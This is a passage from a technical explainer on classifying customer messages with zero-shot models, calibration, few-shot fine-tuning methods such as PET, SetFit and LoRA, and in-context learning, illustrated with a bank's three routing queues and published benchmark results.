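| Emotion (social media posts) | 6 | 58.5% | 57.1% | 56.9% |
| Banking77 (customer intents) | 77 | 79.7% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| CLINC150 (requests to an assistant) | 151 | 89.5% | 88.8% | 68.3% |

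Jev beat Gemma on all 37 datasets and Qwen on 27, but the margins of error overlapped on most of the datasets where it beat Qwen. Gemma came within a point of Jev on film reviews but was 13 points behind on Banking77 and 21 behind on CLINC150. The bank might hardly notice the difference between Jev and Gemma with three queues, but it would with 77 overlapping categories.

All three models score within two points of each other on Emotion, which is also one of BTZSC's two emotion datasets. Its labels come from the hashtags in people's posts, and hashtags can be sarcastic or irrelevant. Since models of such different strength score nearly the same, the labels are probably limiting their scores. BTZSC's low emotion scores are therefore slightly weaker evidence that the models classify emotion poorly.

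Jev did worse when each label was a separate yes-or-no question. On datasets where several labels can apply to one text, its average probability of "yes" was 21%, though only 4% of the labels applied. Jev answers each question separately, without the information that a comment usually expresses only one or two of 28 emotions. Raising the threshold for "yes" helps. On a set of unfair contract terms, thresholds chosen on 1,000 labelled examples raised F1, computed over all labels together, from 0.50 to 0.75, though using those examples means the method is no longer zero-shot.

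The probabilities are still useful for deciding which answers a person should check. On Banking77, Jev correctly classified 96.3% of the half of the messages it was most confident about. Gemma's probabilities are less reliable. Across the datasets with a choice of options, its average confidence was 94%, but its accuracy was 73%.

Some of Jev's accuracy may come from memorized test answers. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, it got 94.3% of the calculation-heavy questions right and 91.3% of the rest, even though its maker lists arithmetic among its weaknesses. Both open models did clearly worse on the calculation-heavy questions than on the rest. Moving the correct answers to other letters made no difference, so Jev wasn't relying on memorized letters, but it could still have memorized the answers themselves. Deußer and colleagues are also cautious about results on other long-established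 English benchmarks, which surely include IMDB.

Geuter and colleagues compared Jev with open models on 9,212 questions from seven public sets of decisions. Jev averaged 88.0%. Without further training, Gemma 4 31B averaged 88.4%, Gemma 4 12B 87.8% and Qwen3.5-4B 76.8%. Much of Gemma 4 12B's closeness to Jev comes from CB, which has only 56 questions but counts for a seventh of the average. Gemma 4 12B got six more of them right than Jev did. Without CB, its average is two points below Jev's.

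Training on 261,561 decisions from other sources, which still counts as zero-shot in the dataset sense, raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 76.8% to 85.0%. The 12B model's average fell from 87.8% to 86.3%, but without the CB dataset it rose by less than a point. Ordinary instruction tuning seems to matter more. Geuter and colleagues' own test combines accuracy and calibration in a score out of 100. With the same prompt, Gemma 4 31B scored 64.0 on this test after pretraining alone and 78.9 after instruction tuning.

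### When label names override definitions

All these scores depend on the wording of the labels. A decision model accepts a short name and a longer definition for each option. The bank might define its technical queue as "anything with an error code, including failed payments" and expect the model to follow that definition. To test whether models do this, Azizi and colleagues changed the names and the definitions separately, using 833 questions from three public datasets and two kinds of open decision model, Laya and VON.

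| What the request contained | Laya | VON |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names and definitions | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Ordinary names only | 85.6% | 51.0% |
| Definitions only, with options named A, B and so on | 79.7% | 85.1% |
| Neither | 56.9% | 51.0% |
| Correct definitions under the wrong names | 13.6% | 85.1% |

Laya can classify text from the label definitions alone, with 79.7% accuracy. But when the label names are meaningful, removing the definitions doesn't lower its accuracy, and when the names and definitions conflict, it follows the names. With the wrong names, Laya's most confident answers were more likely to be wrong than the rest.

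In ordinary datasets, a label's name is usually enough to identify the right answer, but in Azizi and colleagues' generated support tickets, the rule appeared only in the label's definition. One rule was to escalate a ticket if the customer was on the Enterprise plan and wanted money back. Laya got 74.2% right when the labels were "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% when they were "A" and "B". The same change raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, from 78.9% to 90.9%, but lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B from 63.8% to 51.4% because it chose the same letter almost every time.

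The cause was whether the model's input included the label names. Laya's program writes "name: definition" into the input, while VON's writes only the definition and uses the name to report the answer. When Azizi and colleagues removed the names from Laya's input, without changing any weights, it classified 89.1% of the tickets correctly whatever the options were called. When they added the names to VON's input, its accuracy on the public datasets with the wrong names fell from 85.1% to 22.8%. But when the names were informative, removing them lowered Laya's accuracy on the public datasets from 84.9% to 80.7%.

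The bank can check its own model by sending the same message twice, with the same definitions but different queue names. If the probabilities change, the names are affecting the decision. Adding an instruction to ignore the names helps little. It improved Laya's score by only 1.4 points on the generated tickets. Negative questions are also best avoided. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes-or-no questions, the decision models returned almost the same probabilities, so most of their right answers became wrong. The same happened with VON, even though names don't affect its decisions.

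### Unfamiliar names and codes

Organisations often give their categories names that outsiders wouldn't understand. Beskorovainyi took 1,000 Russian requests to a voice assistant, each belonging to one of 18 categories, and reworded the category names in ten ways. The model, Ru-Jev, had already trained on other requests from the same collection, with ordinary category names. Only the names were unfamiliar, so a drop in accuracy shows the effect of the wording. The table compares two releases of the model choosing among all 18 categories. Guessing would get about 6% right.

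| Wording of the category names | Earlier release | Later release |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Russian words | 88% | 89% |
| Department names | 63% | 73% |
| Jargon borrowed from English | 43% | 64% |
| Office slang | 43% | 48% |
| Opaque codes | 10% | 15% |

The earlier release lost half its accuracy when the categories were given names like "вэзер" (the English word "weather" spelled in Cyrillic). Beskorovainyi trained the later release with many labels written in several forms, including English words in Cyrillic letters, and this seems to account for most of the improvement on jargon. The releases differ in other ways too, but a second model trained with the later recipe also did far better on jargon than the earlier release.

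The extra training did not help with codes and abbreviations. On three-letter abbreviations with five options, the releases scored 40% and 38%, where guessing gives 20%. A code like "ВДК" contains almost no information about its category, and training on other words can't add it. If the bank calls its queues Q1, Q2 and Q3, it has to write definitions for them and use a model that accepts definitions as input.

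Some of the improvements also owed less to better understanding than they appeared to. The whole five-point gain on slang labels came from the general-questions category, which the earlier release almost never chose when it had a slang name and the later one chose often. Although more accurate, the later release also made more confident errors on jargon labels with 18 options, so the bank would need to recheck its confidence thresholds after changing its labels.

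### The order of the options

Option order can also change the answer when a model reads all the options together. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, tested eleven open language models on 20 of the Banking77 intents and on 20 newsgroup topics. Reversing the order of the options changed an average of 33% of a model's answers on each dataset.

One reason is that a model may give extra probability to certain positions. Suppose the bank's message should score 1.0 for billing and 1.4 for account, but the label listed first gains 0.8. With billing first, billing wins by 1.8 to 1.4. With account first, account wins by 2.2 to 1.0. Averaging the two runs gives 1.4 for billing and 1.8 for account, which restores the correct gap of 0.4 because each label has had the bonus once.

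Zhang and colleagues do the same with longer lists. They rotate the list until every option has been in every position, then average the logarithms of the probabilities:

*z̄ᵢ* = (1/*K*) Σₜ log *qₜ*(*i*)

Here *K* is the number of options and *qₜ*(*i*) is the probability of option *i* in rotation *t*. If each score is the option's own value *cᵢ* plus a bonus *bⱼ* for its position, every option gets the same total bonus over the *K* rotations. A softmax of the averages therefore gives the same probabilities as a softmax of the *cᵢ* alone.

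Averaging cut the share of answers that changed when the options were reversed from 33% to 14% on the banking intents and to 18% on the newsgroups. It also raised accuracy for all eleven models, by an average of 7.2 points on the banking intents and 5.9 on the newsgroups. Some answers still change because the bonus for each position isn't really fixed. The model also processes each option in the context of the others, and rotation leaves most options beside the same neighbours.

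Running every rotation takes 20 passes per message instead of one. Zhang and colleagues found that the program can sometimes stop early once one option is far enough ahead. In two of four tests, it needed about half the rotations and still gave the same answer as the full set more than 99% of the time. For the bank's three queues, the program would need only three passes.

### Correcting for label bias

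A model can also be biased towards a label regardless of the text. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on a dataset with 14 equally common topics, and it predicted "book" eleven times as often as "artist". GPT-3 generally predicted a topic more often if its name was more common on the web. They corrected for this bias by dividing each label's probability by its probability on an input with no content, such as "N/A".

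The reasoning is easiest to follow if the model's probability for label *y*, given text *x*, is a product of two parts. One is the evidence in the text, *e*(*x*, *y*), and the other is a fixed bias towards the label, *b*(*y*):

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *e*(*x*, *y*) × *b*(*y*) / *Z*(*x*)

*Z*(*x*) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. An input *x₀* with no content should be equally good evidence for every label, so its probabilities are proportional to *b*(*y*) alone. Dividing by them cancels the bias:

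*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y* | *x₀*) ∝ *e*(*x*, *y*)

Suppose a customer writes "The app won't let me pay my bill", and the model gives billing 0.60 and technical 0.40. When the input is just "N/A", it gives billing 0.75 and technical 0.25.

| | Billing | Technical |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the message | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability for "N/A" | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Ratio | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Corrected probability | 0.33 | 0.67 |

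The message now goes to the technical queue. With two labels, the correction is equivalent to raising the threshold for billing from 0.50 to 0.75. With one of Zhao and colleagues' sentiment prompts, GPT-3 called many negative reviews positive, but raising the threshold for positive to 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. Their correction, averaged over three content-free inputs, improved accuracy by up to 30 points and needs no labelled data.

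The method assumes that an empty input is neutral, which is sometimes false. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of judging whether a sentence answers a question. If the question and the sentence are both "N/A", they match, so the model may reasonably give "yes" a higher probability. Dividing by that probability then lowers the score of "yes" for every real pair. *Batch Calibration* instead estimates the bias from the model's average probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled texts.

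The batch average treats any imbalance between the labels as bias, even when the imbalance is real. Suppose 90% of the bank's messages are about billing, and an unbiased model gives billing 0.90 on average. A message with 0.80 for billing and 0.20 for technical would get ratios of 0.89 and 2.00 and go to the technical queue, although it is four times as likely to be about billing. Zhang and colleagues, who use this estimate, warn that it lowers accuracy when one label is much more common than the others. They remove only part of the measured bias, which added 1.5 and 0.7 points on their two 20-option tasks, beyond the gains from rotating the list.

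Definitions can also make the content-free method fail. When Azizi and colleagues applied it to their generated tickets, with the options called "escalate" and "hold", Qwen2.5-7B rose from 78.9% to 86.3% and Laya from 74.2% to 78.1%, but VON fell from 85.2% to exactly 50%, no better than guessing. An empty ticket doesn't come from an Enterprise customer who wants money back, so "hold" should get a high probability. Dividing by that probability removes useful information. The correction also lowered Laya's accuracy when the options were called A and B, so the bank should test it before using it.

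Even a perfect estimate of the bias can fix only errors that are the same for every text. On a set of Russian news headlines, Beskorovainyi's later release chose "politics" far too often. Fitting one adjustment per label on 500 labelled headlines raised its accuracy from 57% to 64%. It still confused politics with the economy more often than the earlier release did, and making "politics" less likely for every headline does not help the model distinguish the two topics.

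## Training a small model on a few examples

The bank can fine-tune a model in several ways on its 24 labelled messages, eight per queue. With so few examples, the result depends heavily on how much the model can already do.

### A new classification layer

The standard method adds a new layer, called a classification head, on top of an encoder. The encoder turns the message *x* into a vector *h*, and the head has one row of weights *wₖ* for each queue:

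p(queue *k* | *x*) = exp(*wₖ* · *h*) / Σⱼ exp(*wⱼ* · *h*)

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for one message is −log *p*(*y* | *x*), where *y* is the right queue. If the model gives the right queue a probability of 0.20, the loss is 1.61. At 0.90 it is only 0.11. In its simplest form, each training step changes every row of the head by

Δ*wₖ* = *η* (1[*k* = *y*] − *pₖ*) *h*

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and 1[*k* = *y*] is 1 for the right queue and 0 for the others. The right queue's row moves towards the message's vector, and the other rows move away from it. The step also changes the encoder, in a direction that depends on the rows.

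The head's rows start as random numbers, so at first they contain no information about what billing is. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) point out in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* that even a two-way choice adds 2,048 new weights with the encoder RoBERTa-large. The model may have to learn these weights from 32 texts.

A few examples may also fit more than one rule. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) illustrates this with three restaurant reviews. The first praises a pizza and has one label, and the second mentions better sushi at half the price and has another. The third calls a pizza average and not worth the price. It could share the first review's label because both are about pizza, or the second's because both mention price. Someone who knew that the task was to find comments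 about prices would immediately choose the second label, but a new head is not given that description.

Schick and Schütze trained RoBERTa-large with a new classification head to sort news articles into four topics. With ten labelled articles, it got 25.0% right, the same as guessing. With 50, it got 82.1% right.

An alternative that needs less compute is the linear probe, which keeps the encoder's weights fixed and trains only the head, usually as a logistic regression. It works poorly on an encoder that has only been pretrained. In *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?*, Uddin, Farazi and colleagues (2026) trained RoBERTa-large on 64 labelled texts for each of 11 datasets. The probe averaged 77.3%, compared with 87.8% for training the whole network. However, training the whole network can push the encoder in unhelpful directions early on, because the head is randomly initialized. Uddin and colleagues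 cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning distorted useful pretrained features, and training the head first avoided the problem.

### Filling in a blank with a label word

An encoder such as RoBERTa has already learned to predict hidden words, and Schick and Schütze's method, Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET), makes use of this. A *pattern* turns the text into a sentence with a blank, and a *verbalizer* assigns a word to each label. For the bank, the pattern could be the customer's message followed by "This is about ___", with the words "billing", "account" and "technical". If *v*(*y*) is the word for label *y*, the model computes

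p(*y* | *x*) = exp(*u* of *v*(*y*) · *h*) / Σ exp(*u* of *v*(*y′*) · *h*)

where the sum runs over all the labels *y′*, *h* is now the vector at the blank, and *u* is the output vector that the model learned for each word in pretraining. The formula has the same shape as the one for a new head, but none of its weights are new. Before any training, the model is already a zero-shot classifier.

PET then has three steps. It fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each of several patterns, since nobody can tell in advance which pattern will work best. The copies together assign probabilities to a large set of unlabelled texts. Finally, an ordinary encoder with a new head trains on those texts and probabilities. In the first step, the loss also includes a little of the original word-prediction task, so that the model doesn't forget its language skills:

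*L* = (1 − *α*) *L*(labels) + *α* *L*(hidden words), with *α* = 0.0001

Trained on the same ten news articles, PET scored 87.5% and the ordinary method scored 25.0%. The examples account for only part of PET's score, because an iterative version of PET also reached 87.5% with no labelled articles, using only the label words and unlabelled text. With 1,000 examples, PET and the ordinary method both scored 86.9%.

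Gao and colleagues dropped the unlabelled texts. Their method, LM-BFF, fine-tunes a single model to fill the blank. It can also search for patterns automatically and place a labelled example from each class beside the text. With 16 examples per class, filling the blank with hand-written patterns raised accuracy on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, from 81.4% to 92.7%.

They also changed the label words to test how much the words' meaning mattered. Replacing "great" and "terrible" with "cat" and "dog" lowered accuracy only to 91.5%. Swapping the two original words, so that "terrible" meant a good review, lowered it to 83.2%, still slightly above the accuracy with a new head. So the method's advantage doesn't come only from the meaning of the words, perhaps because training at the blank is closer to what the encoder did in pretraining. On TREC's question types, where good label words are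 harder to find, the new head was more accurate, with 88.8% against 84.8% for label words.

The advantage also appeared in a larger recent comparison by Uddin and colleagues, who trained RoBERTa-large on 17 datasets with 16 training examples per class and another 16 per class for choosing the settings. The table gives accuracy, with the standard deviation over five sets of examples. In the middle column, the model also has a new head, but training adjusts small added matrices, called low-rank adapters, instead of the encoder's own weights.

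| Dataset | New head | New head with adapters | Filling a blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (2 classes) | 77.2% ± 5.7 | 82.7% ± 3.6 | 89.9% ± 2.2 |
| TREC (6 question types) | 82.5% ± 7.7 | 86.2% ± 4.7 | 84.5% ± 4.4 |
| Yahoo questions (10 topics) | 66.0% ± 1.4 | 66.5% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 69.9% ± 2.8 | 66.4% ± 2.4 | 57.8% ± 7.9 |
| Average of all 17 datasets | 76.5% | 77.4% | 81.6% |

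Filling a blank fails badly on CoLA. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because ungrammatical sentences are too unlike the text RoBERTa learned from. The new head's 69.9% is also poor, since giving every sentence the most common label would score about 69%.

Uddin and colleagues' own method reads RoBERTa's internal vectors through many patterns and uses standard statistical formulas to compute a classifier directly from them, without training the network. It averaged 80.8% on the 17 datasets, less than a point below filling a blank. Much of the gain from fine-tuning at this size therefore seems to come from better ways of reading out what the encoder already contains. The method requires 17 passes through the encoder for every new message.

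### Training on pairs of texts

SetFit, short for Sentence Transformer Fine-tuning, begins with an embedding model instead. Tunstall, Reimers and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts*, designed it to need neither patterns nor label words. It first turns the labelled texts into pairs. A pair has a target of 1 if both texts belong to the same class and 0 if they don't. Training then adjusts the embedding model so that each pair's cosine similarity moves towards its target, typically by lowering the squared difference:

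*L* = (cos(*a*, *b*) − target)²

Suppose two messages have a similarity of 0.6. If both are about billing, the loss is 0.16, and training pulls their vectors together. If one is about billing and the other is technical, the loss is 0.36, and training pushes their vectors apart. After this training, SetFit embeds the original texts again and fits a logistic regression to the new vectors.

Pairing produces many training items from few texts. Two classes of eight texts each give 120 pairs. Each class has 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, which makes 56 same-class pairs, and pairing each text in one class with each text in the other gives 8 × 8 = 64 different-class pairs. Tunstall and colleagues sampled 20 pairs of each kind per class, so their training set for two classes would have had 80. The pairs reuse the same 16 texts, so if all eight technical messages mention the app, every pair of technical messages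 will too.

The number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of classes. Eight messages for each of the 77 classes in banking77 would give 189,420 pairs, of which 2,156 are same-class. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) reports that SetFit soon became impractical to train on some datasets with more than ten classes. Sampling avoids most of this growth. Drawing 20 same-class and 20 different-class pairs for each class in banking77 gives only 3,080 pairs.

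With eight examples per class, SetFit on a model of 110 million parameters averaged 62.3 across five datasets, while RoBERTa-large, which is three times the size, averaged 43.0 with a new classification head. With 64 examples per class, SetFit averaged 75.3 and RoBERTa-large 69.7. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of training on pairs, because SetFit's model had already been trained to place similar texts close together and RoBERTa-large had not.

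A fairer test compares SetFit with a linear probe on the same embedding model. Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, made this comparison with MiniLM, a small embedding model. SetFit beat the probe with two examples per class on banking77 and CLINC150, but fell behind as the number of examples grew. On banking77, the probe reached 79.7% with five examples per class, while SetFit needed ten to reach 80.1%. Replacing MiniLM with a larger embedding model, BGE-large, raised the probe's five-example accuracy to 85.4%. On a different task, *Signals and Queries* (2026) found no benefit from SetFit over logistic regression on the same model without fine-tuning. For the bank, a simple probe on a better embedding model may work better than fine-tuning a weak one, and fitting the probe takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor.

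### Continuing to train an entailment classifier

If the bank already uses an entailment classifier, it can train that model further without adding a head. It pairs each labelled message with the three sentences it uses as hypotheses, one per queue. The right sentence gets the target "entailed" and the other two get "not entailed", so 24 messages produce 24 entailed pairs and 48 not-entailed pairs. The loss is again cross-entropy, now over whether the sentence follows from the message. Developers can use only one wrong sentence per message to balance the two classes.

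The model in this method can already predict whether a label fits a message, which gives it a better starting point than a new classification head. The examples only have to correct its mistakes, such as labeling a failed payment as technical when the bank wants it under billing.

*Less Annotating, More Classifying* (Laurer et al., 2023) tested the approach on eight political science tasks. With 100 to 2,500 labelled texts, its entailment model averaged 10.7 to 18.3 points higher than classical models with no pretraining. With 500 texts, it did about as well as the classical models did with 5,000. This is strong evidence for using a pretrained model, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of entailment training from that of ordinary pretraining. The smallest training set was also about four times as large as the bank's.

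### Low-rank adapters on a generative model

Generative models of several billion parameters can learn from a few examples too, but changing all their weights takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each chosen weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices beside it:

*W′* = *W* + *s* *B* *A*

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* × *r*, *A* is *r* × *k*, and *s* is a fixed scaling number. The rank *r* is small, often 8 or 16. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, which is 0.8% as many. *B* starts at zero, so before training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

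*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA, matched or beat full fine-tuning of GPT-3 with one ten-thousandth of the trainable parameters. A LoRA adapter for RoBERTa-large also takes up only about 3 megabytes, while a fully fine-tuned copy takes up 1.4 gigabytes.

LoRA only determines which weights change, so the developer still has to choose how the model gives its answer. One option is to add a new head, which again starts from random numbers. The other is to train the model to write the label after a prompt, with a cross-entropy loss on the label's tokens. Training then starts from the model's zero-shot ability, as it does with filling a blank.

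Training a new head seems to be the weaker choice when there are few examples and many classes. In Qu's tests, LoRA with a new head did worse than SetFit on banking77 and CLINC150 at every training set size from two to ten examples per class. On TREC and AG News, which have far fewer classes, neither method was consistently better.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, trained Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B with LoRA to follow task instructions. With only ten labelled texts, the models scored nearly as well as they did with the full training sets. They may have needed to learn little more than how to answer, especially if they had seen similar tasks in earlier training. Pecher and colleagues attribute most of the remaining difference in scores between small and large training sets to the examples in the prompt.

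Alderete and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning more carefully, training an encoder and a generative model, each with 400 million parameters, to recognise unsafe requests. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2 to 3 points more accurate than LoRA. On the encoder, the gap disappeared when they used the same search to choose each method's learning rate. On the generative model, training with LoRA to write a one-sentence reason after the label added 4.0 points, but a meaningless sentence of the same length added nothing. However, the study used over 29,000 training texts, far more than a few-example test would. The bank would also need someone or something to write the reasons.

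Larger models may gain more from a moderate number of labels. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) took 13 classification set-ups from published papers and used 500 labels for each. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA closed a median of 97% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy of the papers' own methods, compared with 59% for a fine-tuned encoder. The Qwen model is too large to count as small here, and training it took about an hour per set-up on a data-centre GPU.

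### Why results vary between runs

If the bank labelled a different 24 messages, or repeated the training on the same 24, it could get a noticeably different classifier. One cause is the choice of examples, since eight technical messages might happen to include six about passwords and none about failed logins. Such imbalances mostly even out with thousands of examples, but with eight they can determine what the model learns.

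The random seed is another cause. It determines the starting weights of a new head, the order of the examples, and which parts of the network are temporarily switched off during training to prevent memorization. Alderete and colleagues cite an experiment by Dodge and colleagues in which BERT-large's scores on small datasets had standard deviations of 6 to 10 points when only the seed changed.

The optimisation schedule (the learning rate and the number of steps) also matters. Uddin and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps with eight texts per step, which amounts to 250 passes through a training set of 32 texts. The model will usually have memorised the labels long before the end, so the training loss does little to show when to stop. In Qu's tests, LoRA's default settings gave accuracy more than 20 points lower than settings found by a small search.

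In the earlier table, the new head's results on SST-2 have a standard deviation of 5.7 points. If they roughly follow a bell curve, two runs with different examples and seeds will differ by about 6 points on average, enough to reverse many comparisons between methods. Uddin and colleagues' directly computed classifier has no random training, so its results vary only with the examples, and their standard deviation on SST-2 was 0.7 points. So the choice of examples alone doesn't have to cause large swings, though a network in training may be more sensitive to that choice than a fixed formula is.

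More examples usually help, but they don't always make results more consistent between runs. In Tunstall and colleagues' tests, going from 8 to 64 examples per class cut SetFit's average standard deviation from 4.9 to 1.3 points. For RoBERTa with a new head, it rose from 5.2 to 7.8, largely because of one emotion dataset where it reached 17.2. A spread that wide suggests that some runs learned the task and others largely failed.

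In the worst case, training collapses and the model gives every text the same label. In their main experiments, which used 512 to 8,192 labels, Uddin and colleagues found collapses in 4 of 264 runs with a new head and full fine-tuning, 20 of 264 with adapters, and none of 264 with a blank to fill. The bank could easily detect a collapse by checking whether the model uses all three queues, but a run that is eight points worse than usual is harder to detect.

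Published standard deviations are not all comparable. PET's was below 0.1 points with ten news articles, but it covers three runs with different seeds, and each final model was trained on the combined predictions of many others. It is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy would vary with other sets of ten articles. Pecher and colleagues drew new examples with each new seed and repeated fine-tuning 100 times per setting. They also compared the better method's average minus one standard deviation with the other method's average plus one standard deviation, which raised their estimates of how many labels a small model needs.

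### The hidden cost of a validation set

Developers normally choose the learning rate, the stopping point and the pattern with a validation set of labelled texts kept out of training. A study that trains on 32 texts but chooses its settings with 1,000 others has used 1,032 labels, and it could have trained on all of them. Perez, Kiela and Cho argue in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) that such a method should not count as few-shot.

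Perez and colleagues compared ways of choosing training settings for ADAPET, a successor to PET, on eight language-understanding tasks with 32 training examples each. They tried 16 combinations of two settings, the stopping point and the share of words to hide during training. The best combination, chosen with the validation set, averaged 77.2, while one picked at random would average 73.9. Choosing by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the 32 examples and tests on the rest, gave 73.0, slightly worse than picking at random.

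The 77.2 is probably somewhat too high even for someone with a large validation set, because the same texts were used to choose the settings and measure the score, and the best of 16 attempts usually benefits from some luck. But a lower figure would not make cross-validation any better than a random choice. ADAPET's 73.0 was also below PET's published 74.1, so its apparent improvement over PET depended on labels that a real few-shot user wouldn't have.

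A validation set helps more on some tasks than on others. Gao and colleagues trained their blank-filling model with 16 examples per class and compared three options: fixed settings taken from Schick and Schütze, a validation set as large as the training set, and one ten times as large. On SST-2, accuracy was 92.1%, 92.7% and 93.0%, respectively. On TREC, it was 84.8% with either of the first two options and 89.3% with the third, which used 960 extra labelled questions. Gao and colleagues used the second option for their main results, which therefore relied on 32 labelled examples per class if the validation texts are counted.

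Uddin and colleagues also kept the two sets equal in their few-example test, but they had written some of the patterns earlier, using up to 1,024 labelled validation texts per dataset. This may have inflated the blank-filling method's scores on TREC and some other datasets. They had not revised the SST-2 patterns this way, and blank-filling still beat a new head by nearly 13 points on that dataset.

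Tunstall and colleagues chose SetFit's settings on separate datasets and kept them fixed for the tests. Those datasets were labelled, so Perez and colleagues would not compare SetFit directly with a method that had only the task's own examples. But the bank can reuse the settings without labelling anything. With 24 messages, it would do better to train on all of them using the published defaults than to set some aside for choosing a learning rate. If it labels more messages for testing, it should not use them to choose the settings, or the test score will be too high as well.

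## Examples placed in the prompt

The bank can put its 24 labelled messages in a prompt instead of training a model on them. The prompt starts with an instruction, then gives each message followed by its queue, and ends with the new message and a blank for its label. A generative model can then use the examples to predict the label, which researchers call in-context learning. At about 20 tokens per message, the examples add roughly 500 tokens to every prompt. If they always come before the new message and in the same order, the program can store the network's results for them and process only the new message.

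### What examples tell the model

Labelled examples give a model four kinds of information: the format (a message, then a label), the set of labels, the kind of text to expect, and the mapping, or which texts get which label. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested how much each kind matters by corrupting one at a time. The experiments used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, 26 datasets, and usually 16 examples per prompt.

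Replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 on classification tasks. This result is weaker than it sounds because, with two labels, a random label is right half the time. Some of the models also scored little better than guessing even with correct labels, so their scores could not fall much. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification, though it still did better than with no examples.

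Corrupting the other kinds of information often lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text, but by at most 2 points in an alternative method that measures how probable the text is given each label. Texts without labels, or labels without texts, were about as good as no examples or worse. MetaICL, a model with extra training in using examples, kept 95% of its improvement on classification tasks when the examples were random sentences with random labels.

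A recent result also suggests that format can matter a great deal. Song, Li and Xu (2026), in *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, found that a single example raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AG News headlines from 34% to 84%. One headline can't teach a model to tell business from sport, so the model must already have had most of that ability, and the example probably showed it how to answer.

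### Flipped labels

Flipped labels, unlike random ones, give the model a rule to learn. If the prompt labels every positive review "negative" and every negative review "positive", a model that follows the examples will get most test reviews wrong. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) tested this with 16 examples per class in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. The accuracy of GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters fell at worst to about the level of guessing. The accuracy of a later OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was following the flipped labels most of the time. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what a label's name means.

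Researchers also replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar", so that the model had to learn what each label meant from the examples. Small models lost more accuracy than large ones. On one entailment dataset, Google's PaLM scored close to chance with 8 and 62 billion parameters and did much better only with 540 billion. Instruction tuning raised the 8-billion version's average accuracy with meaningless labels by 9.6 points, but it also made the PaLM models less likely to follow flipped labels.

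The difference between small and large models has since become less clear. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that flipping the labels usually made the open LLaMA and Falcon models significantly less accurate, so those models were using the mapping. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on eight newer models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using eight datasets that covered sentiment, news topics, hate speech, entailment and paraphrase. The table gives accuracy averaged over the eight datasets.

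| Model | No examples | 1 example | 8 examples | 8 with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.3% | 61.6% | 66.9% | 51.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.1% | 64.2% | 71.3% | 53.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 74.7% | 76.4% | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.7% | 77.2% | 78.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5% | 81.3% | 85.4% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained only | 63.2% | 66.0% | 79.7% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 69.5% | 72.7% | 79.3% | 52.8% |
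| Gemma-3-12B | 81.1% | 81.2% | 84.4% | 59.6% |

Krishna Kumar concludes from an "override rate" of exactly zero that small models cannot learn flipped labels. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. With eight flipped examples, the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B got only 37.4% of SST-2's film-review sentences right, so it gave the flipped label to nearly 63% of them. Wei and colleagues count accuracy below 50% as overriding the label's meaning, so this small model succeeded by their standard, with half as many examples as they used for a single class.

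Even so, a model that follows a rule 63% of the time is not much use. If the bank files failed payments under "technical", a few examples will make a small model do the same more often, but not reliably. Sometimes it hardly matters whether the examples are labelled correctly. On QQP, a dataset that tests whether two questions mean the same thing, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B rose from 40.6% with no examples to 78.4% with eight correctly labelled ones, and to 71.6% with eight whose labels were flipped.

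### When examples help and when they lower accuracy

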